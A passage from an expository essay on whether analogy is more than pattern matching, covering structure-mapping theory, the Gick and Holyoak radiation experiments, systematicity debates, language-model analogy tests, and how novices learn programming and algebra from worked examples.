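Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner turned the theory into a program, the structure-mapping engine, which they published in 1989. It takes two lists of statements like those in the table and first looks for pairs that could match. With one set of default values, a pair earns 0.5 for using the same relation, 0.3 for being at the same level (both connecting objects, say, and not whole statements) and 0.4 if their arguments can also be paired. The program combines these as separate pieces of evidence. For the two CONTAIN statements the score is

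1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.4) = 0.79.

The program then passes 80% of this score down to each pair of objects inside the match, so vessel–house and water–heat each receive 0.63. The ON-TOP-OF match also supports vessel–house and raises its score to about 0.86. A match between causal statements passes support down to the relations inside it in the same way. As a result, the program scores connected systems higher without being told which relations are important.

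Next, the program merges compatible matches into the largest mappings it can build, pairing each object with at most one other. It ranks the mappings by total score. Finally, it takes any statements connected to the mapping in the familiar case but missing from the new case, and proposes them as inferences about the new case. In this example, it proposes the causal statement.

Every step is matching, yet the program treats CONTAIN the same way whether the contents are water, heat or grain. It has role-filler independence because its designers gave it statements that already separated relations from objects. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that this leaves the hardest part, deciding how to represent each situation, to the programmer. If the programmer had written LEAK(vessel, water) on one side and COOL-DOWN(house) on the other, the program would have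 found nothing in common. Forbus and colleagues disputed the criticism, but the limitation it describes resembles one in the exemplar formula, which also takes its features as given.

### Finding an analogue and using it

People can be good at mapping and still not benefit from it, because they don't think of the useful case. Gick and Holyoak demonstrated this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

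Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely and a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. The match isn't perfect, because the mines would hurt a large army, among others, whereas strong rays would do the damage themselves.

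Among people who read no story, 8% thought of converging rays. Among those who read about the fortress and heard that the story might help, 76% did. The rate was 49% in a third group, who read a version in which the general splits his troops in the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see. The two stories describe the troop movements in almost identical words, so the gap between 76% and 49% suggests that people used the structure of the general's problem as well as the description of his solution.

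In another experiment, participants memorised the fortress story along with two unrelated ones. Of the 12 who were then told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Without this hint, only 3 of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had used the fortress story. The groups were small, but the difference was very large. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because both groups had recalled about three quarters of the story.

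In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tested whether people do better once they have extracted a general pattern from specific cases. Some participants read a second story, such as one about a fire chief whose helpers surround a fire and throw many buckets of water at once. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that two stories helped more than one, both before and after a hint. People were also more likely to solve the problem when their description of what the stories had in common was closer to the solution.

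In the 1983 study, everyone who read two stories had to compare them. Catrambone and Holyoak asked only some participants to compare the stories, to test whether the second story or the comparison made the difference.

| Study | What participants read first | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gick and Holyoak | no story | 8% | no hint given |
| Gick and Holyoak | fortress story and two unrelated ones | 20% | 92% (separate group) |
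| Gick and Holyoak | fortress story alone | 41% | 76% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak | two similar stories, no comparison | 16% | 74% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak | two similar stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak | the same, then a 30-minute gap | 11% | 71% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak | the same, then a week's gap | 7% | 47% |

The studies used different procedures, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. But within the 1989 study, comparing the stories nearly tripled the number of people who found the solution without a hint, and made no real difference once they had one. Comparison therefore seems to have helped people notice that the stories were relevant, which was what they found hard.

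Even that benefit mostly disappeared after half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, when hardly anyone made the connection unaided, although most could still use the stories when told to. Catrambone and Holyoak got unaided transfer after a week, but only when they used three stories, asked detailed questions about them and reworded the problem to bring out the shared structure. Despite these limits, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) consider comparing examples the best-established way to help people transfer relations.

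An analogy can also mislead people or narrow their thinking. In one of the 1980 experiments, participants had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another, 10 went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 participants suggested this. People who read the general's solution also came up with fewer ideas of other kinds. Only 2% of them proposed protecting the healthy tissue in some way, compared with 28% of people who read no story.

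### What brings an old case to mind

Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Forbus compared analogy and surface similarity directly in 1993. Participants read a large set of stories and later saw new ones that resembled them in different ways. They wrote down any original story that came to mind, then judged how sound each match was, meaning how far one story would support conclusions about the other.

In one original story, a hunter shoots at a hawk with arrows that have no feathers, and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. In a new story with the same structure, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack and offers to sell its advanced computers to the attacker, who promises peace. In a second new story, with similar characters but a different ending, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman in return for a promise to leave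 eagles alone, but he shoots her anyway, with an arrow that carries her feathers.

Stories like the one about the eagle reminded people of the hawk story, but they judged matches like the story about the computers to be sounder. So the same people relied on surface features to find a case and on structure to assess it. Someone who thought of the hawk story when reading about the eagle could still see that the two stories teach opposite lessons.

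Critics replied that memorising a researcher's stories is unlike ordinary life. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people produced many more analogies when asked to argue persuasively than when given a memory task. But they might have invented those analogies on the spot, without retrieving anything from memory. Trench and Minervino therefore used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They described a new situation with the same structure as a scene in a film and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the situation also resembled the scene on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't.

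Gentner takes this as support for her side of the dispute, and the difference is substantial. But 30% is well above zero, so people do sometimes find a case by its structure alone. Experts do so more often in their own field, perhaps because they have schemas and technical terms for its recurring patterns. Surface features are also a better guide outside the laboratory than in experiments designed to make them misleading, because things that look alike often work alike.

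These findings make comparisons with language models harder to interpret. Most analogy tests give the model both cases, which is like giving a person the fortress story and saying it will help. A good score shows that the model can map one case onto another, but not that it would have thought of the useful case by itself. Conversely, a model that overlooks a distant analogy is doing what most people in these experiments did.

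### Whether networks can keep roles and fillers apart

Mapping requires a system to keep track of which object plays which part. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then becoming popular as models of the mind, could not explain how people do this.

Fodor and Pylyshyn began by observing that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. We would expect this if thoughts were built from parts, with "John" being the same part in either position, and if mental processes operated on the arrangement of those parts. But a network could represent these two thoughts with separate, unconnected units, and it would be just as easy to build a network that had only one of them. So even if some networks are systematic,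 the fact that the mind is a network wouldn't explain why people are. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that if a designer built in parts and positions, the network would merely be the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

Paul Smolensky answered by showing how a network could bind fillers to roles without a separate unit for each thought. Suppose a network represents a dog by the numbers (2, 1) and a cat by (4, 3). If it represents a scene by adding them, then "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" both come out as (6, 4), and nothing shows who is chasing whom. Smolensky's method gives each role its own numbers too, such as (1, 0) for the chaser and (0, 1) for the one who runs away. The scene is then

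dog ⊗ chaser + cat ⊗ runaway,

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. The result is a grid with a column for each role. For this scene the chaser's column holds (2, 1) and the runaway's column holds (4, 3), and they swap places if the cat does the chasing. Multiplying the grid by (1, 0) recovers the chaser, whatever animal it is.

This proves that networks can have role-filler independence. Fodor and his supporters replied that it doesn't explain why a network must have it, since a different network could be wired without it. Another objection to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is that people are less systematic than it assumes. For example, Studdiford and Lupyan's participants judged compass directions better for cities than for paintings. Fodor and Pylyshyn could attribute such lapses to performance rather than competence.

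A third possibility is that systematicity comes from practice. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages. In each one, the network saw example instructions with their outputs and then had to carry out new instructions. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could improve only by getting better at working out the parts of a new language and recombining them.

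They also gave 25 people a task of this kind. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "wif" means a green circle, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. People gave the systematic answer about four times in five, and the network did about as well. It also made some of the same mistakes, such as treating every word as the name of a single circle. But the researchers had included such errors in its training, so the shared mistakes are weak evidence that the network and people use the same process.

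The experiment undermines the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to be systematic. But the network had trained on a huge number of similar tasks, while the people had only their ordinary experience of language. On a standard machine-learning test, the network also failed when the instructions called for longer outputs than those in its training. A person who understands "three times" could probably follow "eight times", so the network may have learned to recombine parts only within a familiar range.

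### The dispute over letter strings

Lake and Baroni designed their training to produce systematic behaviour, but developers of language models mostly did not, so GPT-3's results in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023) were a surprise. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak (who had run the radiation experiments four decades earlier) and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as university students, or better, on most of their analogy problems. The problems included number grids modelled on a standard intelligence test, word analogies and letter strings. People were still better at matching stories by their causal structure.

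In a letter-string problem, abcd changes to abce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. The usual answer is ijkm, because the change replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that models did well on these problems because the ordinary alphabet appears so often in their training data. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes how they tried alphabets with the letters in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. One of them swapped b and u in the normal alphabet, so that u followed a and b followed t. If aucd changes to auce in this alphabet, qrst should change to qrsb. People still did well, but all the GPT models tested did worse than with the normal alphabet. Mitchell concluded that models lack the ability to carry a concept into a new situation,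 which she considers central to understanding.

The drop in accuracy is good evidence that those models depended on familiar material, but it is less clear that they failed at the analogy itself. A model that answers qrsu has found the relation, which is to move the last letter forward by one, but has applied it in the wrong alphabet. An answer like qrse, which copies the e from the example, would show that the model had missed the relation. Both answers count as errors, so the overall score doesn't distinguish failing to find the relation from failing to apply it.

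Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also require a solver to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it could look up the positions and did about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet, so trouble reading the list can't entirely explain the difficulty. People needed no programs, but a person who runs a finger along the printed alphabet is also using an outside aid, and we would still credit that person with the reasoning.

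These results come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which had to answer with little or no intermediate text. A reasoning model can write out the altered alphabet and number its letters before answering. In a 2025 study, Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues tested several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. When the grids were supplied as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but the rules the models stated were more often than people's based on incidental details that happened to fit the examples. When the grids were supplied as images, a model sometimes stated the intended rule but applied it wrongly.

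OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3, so this result doesn't measure what the newest systems can do. But it shows why accuracy on analogy problems no longer settles the dispute. A solver can reach the right answer by a surface shortcut, or find the right relation and still get the answer wrong. A stated rule is also imperfect evidence, because a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

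### Variables inside a model

Researchers have therefore looked inside models for something that behaves like a variable, a slot that different objects can fill. Yukang Yang, Webb and colleagues did this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Their main task used the ABA and ABB patterns that Gary Marcus had played to infants. The model saw a few sequences that followed one pattern and then had to finish a new sequence made of different tokens.

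The researchers found three groups of attention heads that appear to work in succession. Suppose the examples follow the pattern ABA and the new sequence begins "do re". Heads in the early layers label each token by its relation to the others, so "do" becomes an A and "re" a B. Heads in the middle layers use the pattern of labels to predict that another A comes next. Heads in the later layers look up which token is currently the A and produce "do". The researchers also intervened on these heads, for instance by transplanting activity from a sequence with one pattern into a sequence with another. The model's predictions shifted as the proposed mechanism implies, so the labels capture something that affects the model's output.

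Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) watched such a mechanism develop in a small network. They trained it to give the value of a variable in simple programs such as "a = 5, b = a, c = b". The programs also contained irrelevant assignments, so the network had to follow the right chain. At first it guessed numbers. Then it favoured values from early lines of the program, a shortcut that often gave the right answer. It learned only later to trace a variable back through the chain to its value. Variables were not built into the network, and its design didn't guarantee that it would acquire them, but using them eventually worked better on the training task than the shortcut.

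This weakens the claim that a network trained on prediction can only match appearances. Fodor might have replied that such a network has come to implement a system of symbols, but he would then have conceded that a language model can have the kind of process that was supposed to set people apart.

It is unclear how much models rely on these mechanisms in ordinary use, because short sequences and toy programs are far simpler than the fortress story, in which nobody has labelled the roles in advance. Studdiford and Lupyan also found both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads in the models they examined. A model may therefore treat a relation as a variable in one setting and be swayed by the particular objects in another, as people are.

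### Whether analogy is a separate process

Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, propose that people find analogies and ordinary similarities by the same process, aligning two mental representations and looking for common structure. Gentner had already described the difference between analogy and literal similarity as a continuum in 1983, because two things with the same relations can share few or many attributes. On this view, analogy is matching over relations, and the structure-mapping engine shows that such matching can be precise enough for a computer to carry out.

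The evidence that analogy is a separate process from matching is weaker. People use one kind of similarity to find cases and another to judge them, which distinguishes retrieval from mapping but doesn't show that analogy is something other than matching. The evidence does support the view that matching over relations requires more than the exemplar formula offers, because the system has to represent relations apart from the objects they connect and keep its pairings consistent.

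If analogy were a separate process from pattern matching, a critic could accept every result about pattern matching in models and still deny that models reason by analogy. The critic would have to identify what people have and models lack, and show that more data, memory or computing would not supply it. The failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on altered alphabets can't show this, because later changes in training and use might remove them.

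If analogy is matching over relations, saying that a model "only" matches patterns is not an objection by itself. Models would still differ in kind from people if they could not represent relations apart from particular objects, but the work on variables suggests that they can, at least in simple tasks. The remaining questions are how reliably models and people do this when the objects are unfamiliar, and how often they find a useful case without a hint. In the radiation experiments, between 6% and 47% of people found one without a hint, depending on what they had read, how long ago they had read it, and whether they had compared it with another case. Tests that give a model both halves of the analogy don't measure how often it would find a useful case unprompted.

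## How novices learn to program from examples

People in the radiation experiments often failed to think of the fortress story. Beginners in a programming course rarely have to recall an example, because the textbook is open at a solved one that resembles the next exercise. Studies of these beginners therefore show how far people can get by adapting an example they already have, and what they still can't do.

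### Turning one function into another

In the early 1980s, John Anderson and other psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University recorded beginners thinking aloud as they learned LISP, a programming language built around lists. The beginners had read a general description of how to define a function, but when they wrote their own, they relied mainly on a textbook example and changed it to fit (John Anderson, Robert Farrell and Ron Sauers, *Learning to Program in LISP*, 1984).

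Anderson's group also studied recursive functions, which solve a problem by calling themselves on a smaller version of it. Here is one that adds up a list of numbers, written in plain words instead of LISP:

```
sum(list):
    if the list is empty, return 0
    otherwise, return first(list) + sum(rest(list))
```

For the list 4, 7, 2, the function returns 4 plus the sum of the list 7, 2. That sum is 7 plus the sum of the one-item list 2, which is 2 plus the sum of an empty list. The sum of an empty list is 0, so the total is 13.

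Suppose a beginner has this function and needs one that counts the items in a list. The answer is:

```
length(list):
    if the list is empty, return 0
    otherwise, return 1 + length(rest(list))
```

The two functions have the same shape, so the beginner can copy most of the text, but some parts take more thought than others.

| Part of the example | In the new function | What the beginner has to do |
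|---|---|---|
| the test for an empty list, and rest(list) | unchanged | copy |
| the name "sum", in two places | "length" | replace both |
| first(list) | 1 | understand that each item now counts once, whatever its value |
| 0 | unchanged | copy, though it is right only because an empty list has no items |

A beginner who adapts a sum function to count the items in a list, but changes only the names and keeps first(list), has still written a sum function. It returns 13 instead of 3 for the list 4, 7, 2. Returning 0 for an empty list is right for counting but wrong for a function that multiplies the numbers. Someone who changes the + to × and copies the 0 gets 4 × 7 × 2 × 0, and the answer will be 0 for every list. The function has to return 1 for an empty list, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. A beginner can't see this from the text of the example and has to know what the 0 was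 for.

### From an example to a rule

*Learning to Program Recursion* (Pirolli, Anderson and Farrell, 1984) describes a learner, SS, who had about 15 hours of experience with LISP. (Pirolli and Anderson published a fuller study in 1985.) Her first recursive function was SETDIFF, which takes two lists and returns the items in the first that are not in the second. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it should return 1. Her textbook had an example, INTERSECTION1, which returns the items that are in both lists, here 2 and 3. SS went through the example one condition at a time, working out the matching condition for SETDIFF and then deciding what SETDIFF should do in that case. If an item was also in the second list, INTERSECTION1 kept it, so SETDIFF had to leave it out.

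The researchers wrote a computer simulation of SS that solved the problem as SS did and then condensed its steps into a production rule, an instruction of the form "if this is the goal, do that". The rule applies when the goal is to write a recursive function on two sets. It calls for four cases: the first set is empty, the second set is empty, the first item of the first set is also in the second set, and anything else. Since the rule doesn't mention INTERSECTION1, a learner who has the rule no longer needs the example. The rule is a schema that leaves open what the function should do in each case.

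The next exercise was SUBSET, which checks whether one set lies wholly inside another. It has the same four cases, and both SS and the simulation wrote it successfully. The exercise after that was POWERSET, which returns every subset of a set. For a set containing a and b, these are the empty set, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. The rule doesn't apply here because there is no second set to compare with. A recursive solution first finds the subsets of {b}, which are the empty set and {b}. It then adds a to a copy of each and puts the two groups together. SS had great difficulty with this because she didn't know how to combine the result of a recursive call with something else. After solving it, she could combine results this way in other functions.

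An eight-year-old called J copied more literally. She was learning LOGO, a language often used for drawing, and had an example program that drew nested circles. To draw nested squares, she changed the program's name and replaced the circle command with the square command. She kept everything else, including the numbers. Afterwards she had great difficulty writing other recursive programs.

Pirolli and colleagues conjecture that what people can transfer depends on how abstractly they drew the original analogy. SS and J fit the conjecture, but they are only two people, and they differed in age, experience and programming language. The simulation is also limited evidence because the researchers built it to reproduce what SS did. It shows that someone could learn this way, but SS may have learned differently.

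Trafton and Reiser (1993), in *The contributions of studying examples and solving problems to skill acquisition*, tested whether people form such rules while studying an example or while adapting it to solve a problem. If they form the rule while studying, delaying the practice problem should matter little. If they form it while adapting the example, a delay should hurt, because they may no longer remember the example well enough to use it. They found that separating the problems from the examples did hinder learning.

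In 1984, Anderson and his colleagues kept examples out of their computer tutor for programming because they thought that adapting an example could help students finish an exercise without necessarily helping them learn. He later put great weight on examples. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, attributes the skill of writing recursive programs to about 500 production rules and holds that "one fundamentally learns to solve problems by mimicking examples of solutions". He means more than copying, so the quotation is weaker support for the claim that people match patterns than it sounds. In his account, a student who sees 3x + 7 = 13 turned into 3x = 6 has to recognise that 7 + 6 = 13 before they can form a rule from the step.

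This progression from examples to rules is the reverse of the one in the categorisation experiments, where people tended to start with a rule and later relied on remembered examples. Anderson and colleagues fit both progressions into four overlapping stages. Learners first work by analogy with an example, then form a rule they can state, then apply the rule without having to recall it, and finally may just remember the answers to familiar problems. SS started with an example because, unlike the participants in those experiments, she had no ready-made rule.

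### Programming plans

More experienced programmers also depend on stored patterns. Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich called them programming plans in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984). A plan is a standard piece of code for a common job, such as keeping a running total or finding the largest number in a series. To test whether programmers use plans, Soloway and Ehrlich asked 139 students, 94 finishing a first programming course and 45 more advanced, to fill gaps in short programs.

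One program read ten numbers and kept the largest so far in a variable called Max, which started at 0. It read each number into a variable called Num and replaced Max with Num if "Num __ Max" was true, where the missing sign is >. In another version, Max started at 1,000,000. That makes sense only if the program is meant to find the smallest number, so the missing sign is <, despite the variable's name.

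The advanced students did much better than the beginners on programs that followed the usual conventions. On programs that broke the conventions, the advanced students did only about as well as the beginners and often gave an answer that would have been right in a conventional program. If they had worked through each program instruction by instruction, the conventions should have made much less difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that skilled programmers recognise familiar patterns and that these patterns can mislead them.

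The advanced students' drop in accuracy doesn't show that they couldn't have solved the problem another way. They could presumably have found the right sign by trying a few numbers if they had suspected a trick. GPT models' accuracy dropped similarly on Lewis and Mitchell's altered alphabets. If such a drop proved that an ability was missing, it would also prove that advanced programming students can't understand a ten-line program. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the name Max misled the students, whereas the models were shown the altered alphabet.

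### What beginners miss when they copy

People working on their own programming projects have to find suitable examples themselves, whereas textbooks provide examples chosen to suit their exercises. Wang, Kwatra and colleagues (2021), in *Novices' Learning Barriers When Using Code Examples in Open-Ended Programming*, gave 44 university students a gallery of 48 examples to draw on while programming in Snap!, a language in which people build programs by joining blocks on a screen. Some students worked in pairs, which made 31 groups. Of these, 27 looked in the gallery and 17 opened at least one example. Those 17 groups opened 77 examples in all, counting each once per group, and got code from 19 of them to work in their own programs.

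That is only a quarter, but students also opened examples just to see whether they were relevant. Wang and colleagues also counted 10 unsuccessful attempts to use an example, so about two thirds of the attempts succeeded. The failures show more clearly what copying requires. One student who wanted a ball to bounce off a paddle found an example of bouncing, but it was for a vertical collision and the student needed a horizontal one. The student couldn't work out how many degrees the ball should turn and gave up on the example.

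Examples in which several characters interacted were especially hard to use. Students got only 4 of 34 to work, compared with 15 of the other 43. The gap was similar among the shortest examples (3 of 23 compared with 9 of 26), so length doesn't explain it. To use an example with several characters, a student has to decide which of them corresponds to which character in the project. One student copied code to the wrong character for this reason. This is the mapping step of an analogy, and students still have to do it themselves when the example is on the screen.

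Students also tended to look for examples by appearance. Almost half of their 63 searches were for things such as "airplane" or "dining room", although the gallery was organised by what a program did. This resembles how people remember stories with similar characters more readily than stories with a similar structure. But the search box matched search terms only against the names of examples, so the students may have known what they wanted the airplane to do but not what to type.

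Copying can also hide that a beginner doesn't know what a program will do when it runs. In 2001, an international group led by Michael McCracken reported that students at the end of their first courses averaged about 23 points out of 110 on a programming task, possibly because they couldn't break a problem into smaller ones. *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers* (2004), by Raymond Lister and colleagues, tested the more basic skill of reading code. Students in seven countries answered 12 multiple-choice questions, which asked for the result of running a short program or for the piece that would complete one. About a quarter of the students got four or fewer right, not far above what guessing would give.

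The first kind of question requires only tracing, which means following a program line by line and tracking each variable's value. A student who can't do this has no reliable way to check whether a copied program does what they want. They can run it, but if the result is wrong, they won't know which part to change.

Recursive programs make the gap easy to see. George (2000) cites several studies in which beginners understood recursion as a loop, in which the computer goes back to the start and repeats. Compare these two programs, with *n* starting at 3:

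```
down(n): if n > 0, print n, then run down(n − 1)
up(n):   if n > 0, run up(n − 1), then print n
```

The program "down" prints 3, 2, 1. The program "up" prints 1, 2, 3, because the computer can't print the 3 until it has finished the calls for smaller numbers. A beginner who thinks of each program as a loop will predict the output of "down" correctly, but probably not that of "up". J's drawing program had the form of "down", so she could have taken it for a loop without noticing anything wrong.

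Even with explanations, novices may not fully understand an example. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed 971 first-year students a recursive function much like the sum function and three explanations of it written by the language model GPT-4o. About 88% correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the recursive step. When the students had to compare recursion with a loop in their own words, only 40% to 48% gave a correct and complete answer, depending on which explanations they had read. The written question was probably harder, and some students may not have bothered to answer it fully, so not all of the difference reflects a lack of understanding. But the results suggest that recognising a correct statement about a program is easier than explaining the program.

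Beginning programmers do match patterns, but the reply best describes those who can't yet program on their own. A defender who compares a language model with such a beginner still has to explain how the model writes working software. Models may match patterns more abstractly, as SS did when she adapted the conditions of INTERSECTION1, or they may also have acquired something like the ability to trace.

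### Tracing, explaining and writing

If tracing matters, students who are good at it should also be good at writing programs. In 2008, Mike Lopez and colleagues found this relationship in the exam results of an introductory course. Scores on tracing and on explaining code in plain English together accounted for 46% of the variation in scores on writing code. Explaining code meant giving its purpose, such as "it checks whether the list is in order", instead of describing each line. In 2009, Lister, Colin Fidge and Donna Teague reported that students at another university who couldn't trace code usually couldn't explain it either, while those who wrote code reasonably well could usually do both.

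This pattern suggests that students learn to trace code first, then to explain it, and then to write it. But exams taken at a single point in time can't show which skill came first, and a student who works hard or is good at reasoning may do better at all three.

An experiment by Pirolli and colleagues also complicates the sequence. One group learned recursion by considering what a computer does at each step as it runs a recursive function. The other learned that a recursive function returns a simple answer in the simplest cases, and that for other cases the programmer can assume a smaller version of the problem has already been solved. Both groups then had to write four recursive programs correctly. The first group took 5,116 seconds on average, and the second took 3,444, about a third less.

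To write the length function in the second way, a student can think, "If I knew how many items came after the first, I would add 1," without tracing any calls. Someone who traces the function on a long list has to remember many unfinished additions, so tracing isn't always the best way to come up with a program. But the experiment measured only how long people took to write correct programs. Tracing is still one of the main ways to find out why a program gives the wrong answer.

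Knowing what a step does and knowing its purpose may also support each other. In *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 20 students with some programming experience planned a solution in words before writing it. Half also had to trace their plan on a list of numbers. The tracing group's plans had about two fewer steps and described more of the goals behind them, while the other plans read more like code. One student worked with the numbers before putting the idea into words. The groups were too small to conclude much, but the result fits the idea that tracing can help people see a step's purpose as well as its effect.

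Teachers can also state the purpose of a group of steps in the example itself, using a short caption called a subgoal label, such as "decide what to return for an empty list". Lauren Margulieux, Mark Guzdial and Richard Catrambone (2012) used examples to teach students to build phone apps. Students whose examples had subgoal labels did better on new tasks, including a week later. Everyone's examples contained the same code, so students who only copied it should have gained nothing from the labels.

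Later results were less consistent. Briana Morrison, Margulieux and Guzdial (2015) gave labels to students learning to write loops but didn't find the expected benefit. In a study of a whole introductory course, Margulieux, Morrison and Adrienne Decker (2020) found that students with labelled examples did better on quizzes and were less likely to fail or withdraw, but their average exam scores were no higher. Labels may therefore mainly help students who would otherwise fall behind.

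### Whether programming improves other thinking

A student who has learned what recursion or a loop is for might be able to use the idea outside programming. Pea and Kurland (1984) rejected both the view that learning to program is only picking up facts about a language and the popular belief that it makes people better thinkers in general. In one of their studies from that period, children who had spent a year programming in LOGO were no better at planning a set of classroom chores than children who hadn't.

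The evidence since then is more positive. Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros combined 105 studies in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (2019). On average, students who had learned to program outscored those who hadn't by 0.75 standard deviations on tasks closely related to programming (near transfer) and by 0.47 on other kinds of thinking (far transfer). If scores are normally distributed, the average student who had learned to program did better than about 77% of the comparison group on near transfer and about 68% on far transfer.

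The far effects were larger for creative thinking and mathematics than for reasoning, and there was hardly any for literacy. Effects were smaller when the comparison group had received some other teaching, so part of the benefit may come from getting extra lessons of any kind. They were also larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that the averages are somewhat too high. A 2024 review by Chiara Montuori and colleagues also found benefits from teaching children to code or to think about problems in similar ways. These benefits were largest for problem solving and much smaller for working memory and the ability to hold back a first response.

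We would expect little far transfer if students learned only to copy and adapt programs, and a far effect close to the near one if they learned a general way of thinking. The averages lie between these extremes, but the estimate for near transfer is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.11), so the gap between near and far may be larger or smaller than it looks. The averages also combine students who understood the programs they wrote with students who mostly copied them, and the two groups may have gained very different amounts.

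## How novices learn mathematics from examples

A pupil who copies a step in algebra can't run it to see whether it works, as a beginner can with a copied program, and a wrong line on paper looks much like a right one. Even so, school mathematics provides much of the evidence that people can learn from examples, and much of the evidence that examples can mislead them.

### Studying solutions instead of finding them

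A worked example is a problem shown with every step of its solution. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) includes one about a box that holds three red balls and two white ones. The problem is to find the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white one, without putting the first ball back. The first ball is red with probability 3/5. That leaves four balls, two of them white, so the second is white with probability 2/4. Multiplying these gives 6/20, or 3/10.

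Many teachers preferred to let pupils find such solutions for themselves. The psychologist John Sweller came to doubt this approach after watching undergraduates solve number puzzles. They had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. To get from 15 to 19, for example, they could go through 45, 16 and 48. Alternating the two moves solved every puzzle. In *Story of a Research Program*, Sweller recalls that nearly all the students solved the puzzles by search, but very few noticed the alternation.

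In 1985, Sweller and Graham Cooper published five experiments on algebra problems such as "(a + b)/c = d, solve for a". They first compared students from Year 9, Year 11 and university. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at distinguishing similar-looking equations that needed different solutions, which suggests that they had stored schemas for them. In the other experiments, some students solved every problem unaided while others studied worked examples. Studying the examples took much less time than solving the problems, and the students who studied them went on to solve similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, these students took roughly half as long as the others and made a fifth as many errors, according to Andy Matuschak's reading notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*.

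Both advantages applied only to new problems with the same structure as the examples. Someone who has learned to solve (a + b)/c = d for a can solve (p + q)/r = s for p by the same two steps, multiplying and then subtracting. Solving the first equation for c takes a different second step, so a schema that covers only the first case doesn't help. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices have only a few such schemas, and that general rules may emerge only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems. But the students who had solved everything unaided showed no clear advantage on the changed problems either, so the extra searching doesn't seem to have made them more flexible.

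Zhu and Simon went further in 1987 and taught mostly through examples and exercises, with little lecturing. One of their topics was factorisation. A pupil might see that x² + 5x + 6 = (x + 2)(x + 3) and that x² + 7x + 12 = (x + 3)(x + 4), and then have to factorise x² + 9x + 20. The pupil has to notice that the two numbers in the brackets add up to the middle coefficient and multiply to give the last number, so here they are 4 and 5. Zhu and Simon recorded 20 students thinking aloud as they learned this way. The students could tell when the procedure applied, so they hadn't just memorised it, and most could use their understanding of factorisation to check their results.

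A class at a Chinese middle school also used this method for a three-year course in algebra and geometry, and reportedly finished it in two years. That is impressive, but it was a single class, and people's enthusiasm for a new method can improve its results. The pupils had few lectures, but somebody still had to choose and order the examples, and a teacher's judgement guided them about which cases to compare.

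A later study, *Cue recognition and cue elaboration in learning from examples* (Zhu, Lee and colleagues, 1996), reports that students learned production rules from the examples, like the one SS formed from her programming textbook. They attended mostly to the "if" part, so they were mainly learning when to do something, which is hard to pick up by copying the steps.

### Why the advantage reverses

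Sweller attributes the benefit of worked examples to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. A novice who searches for a solution must keep track of the goal, the current equation and the possible moves. The theory, as *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems* describes it, is that this search uses up mental resources the learner needs to acquire a schema. A worked example removes the search, so the learner can focus on how each step follows from the one before.

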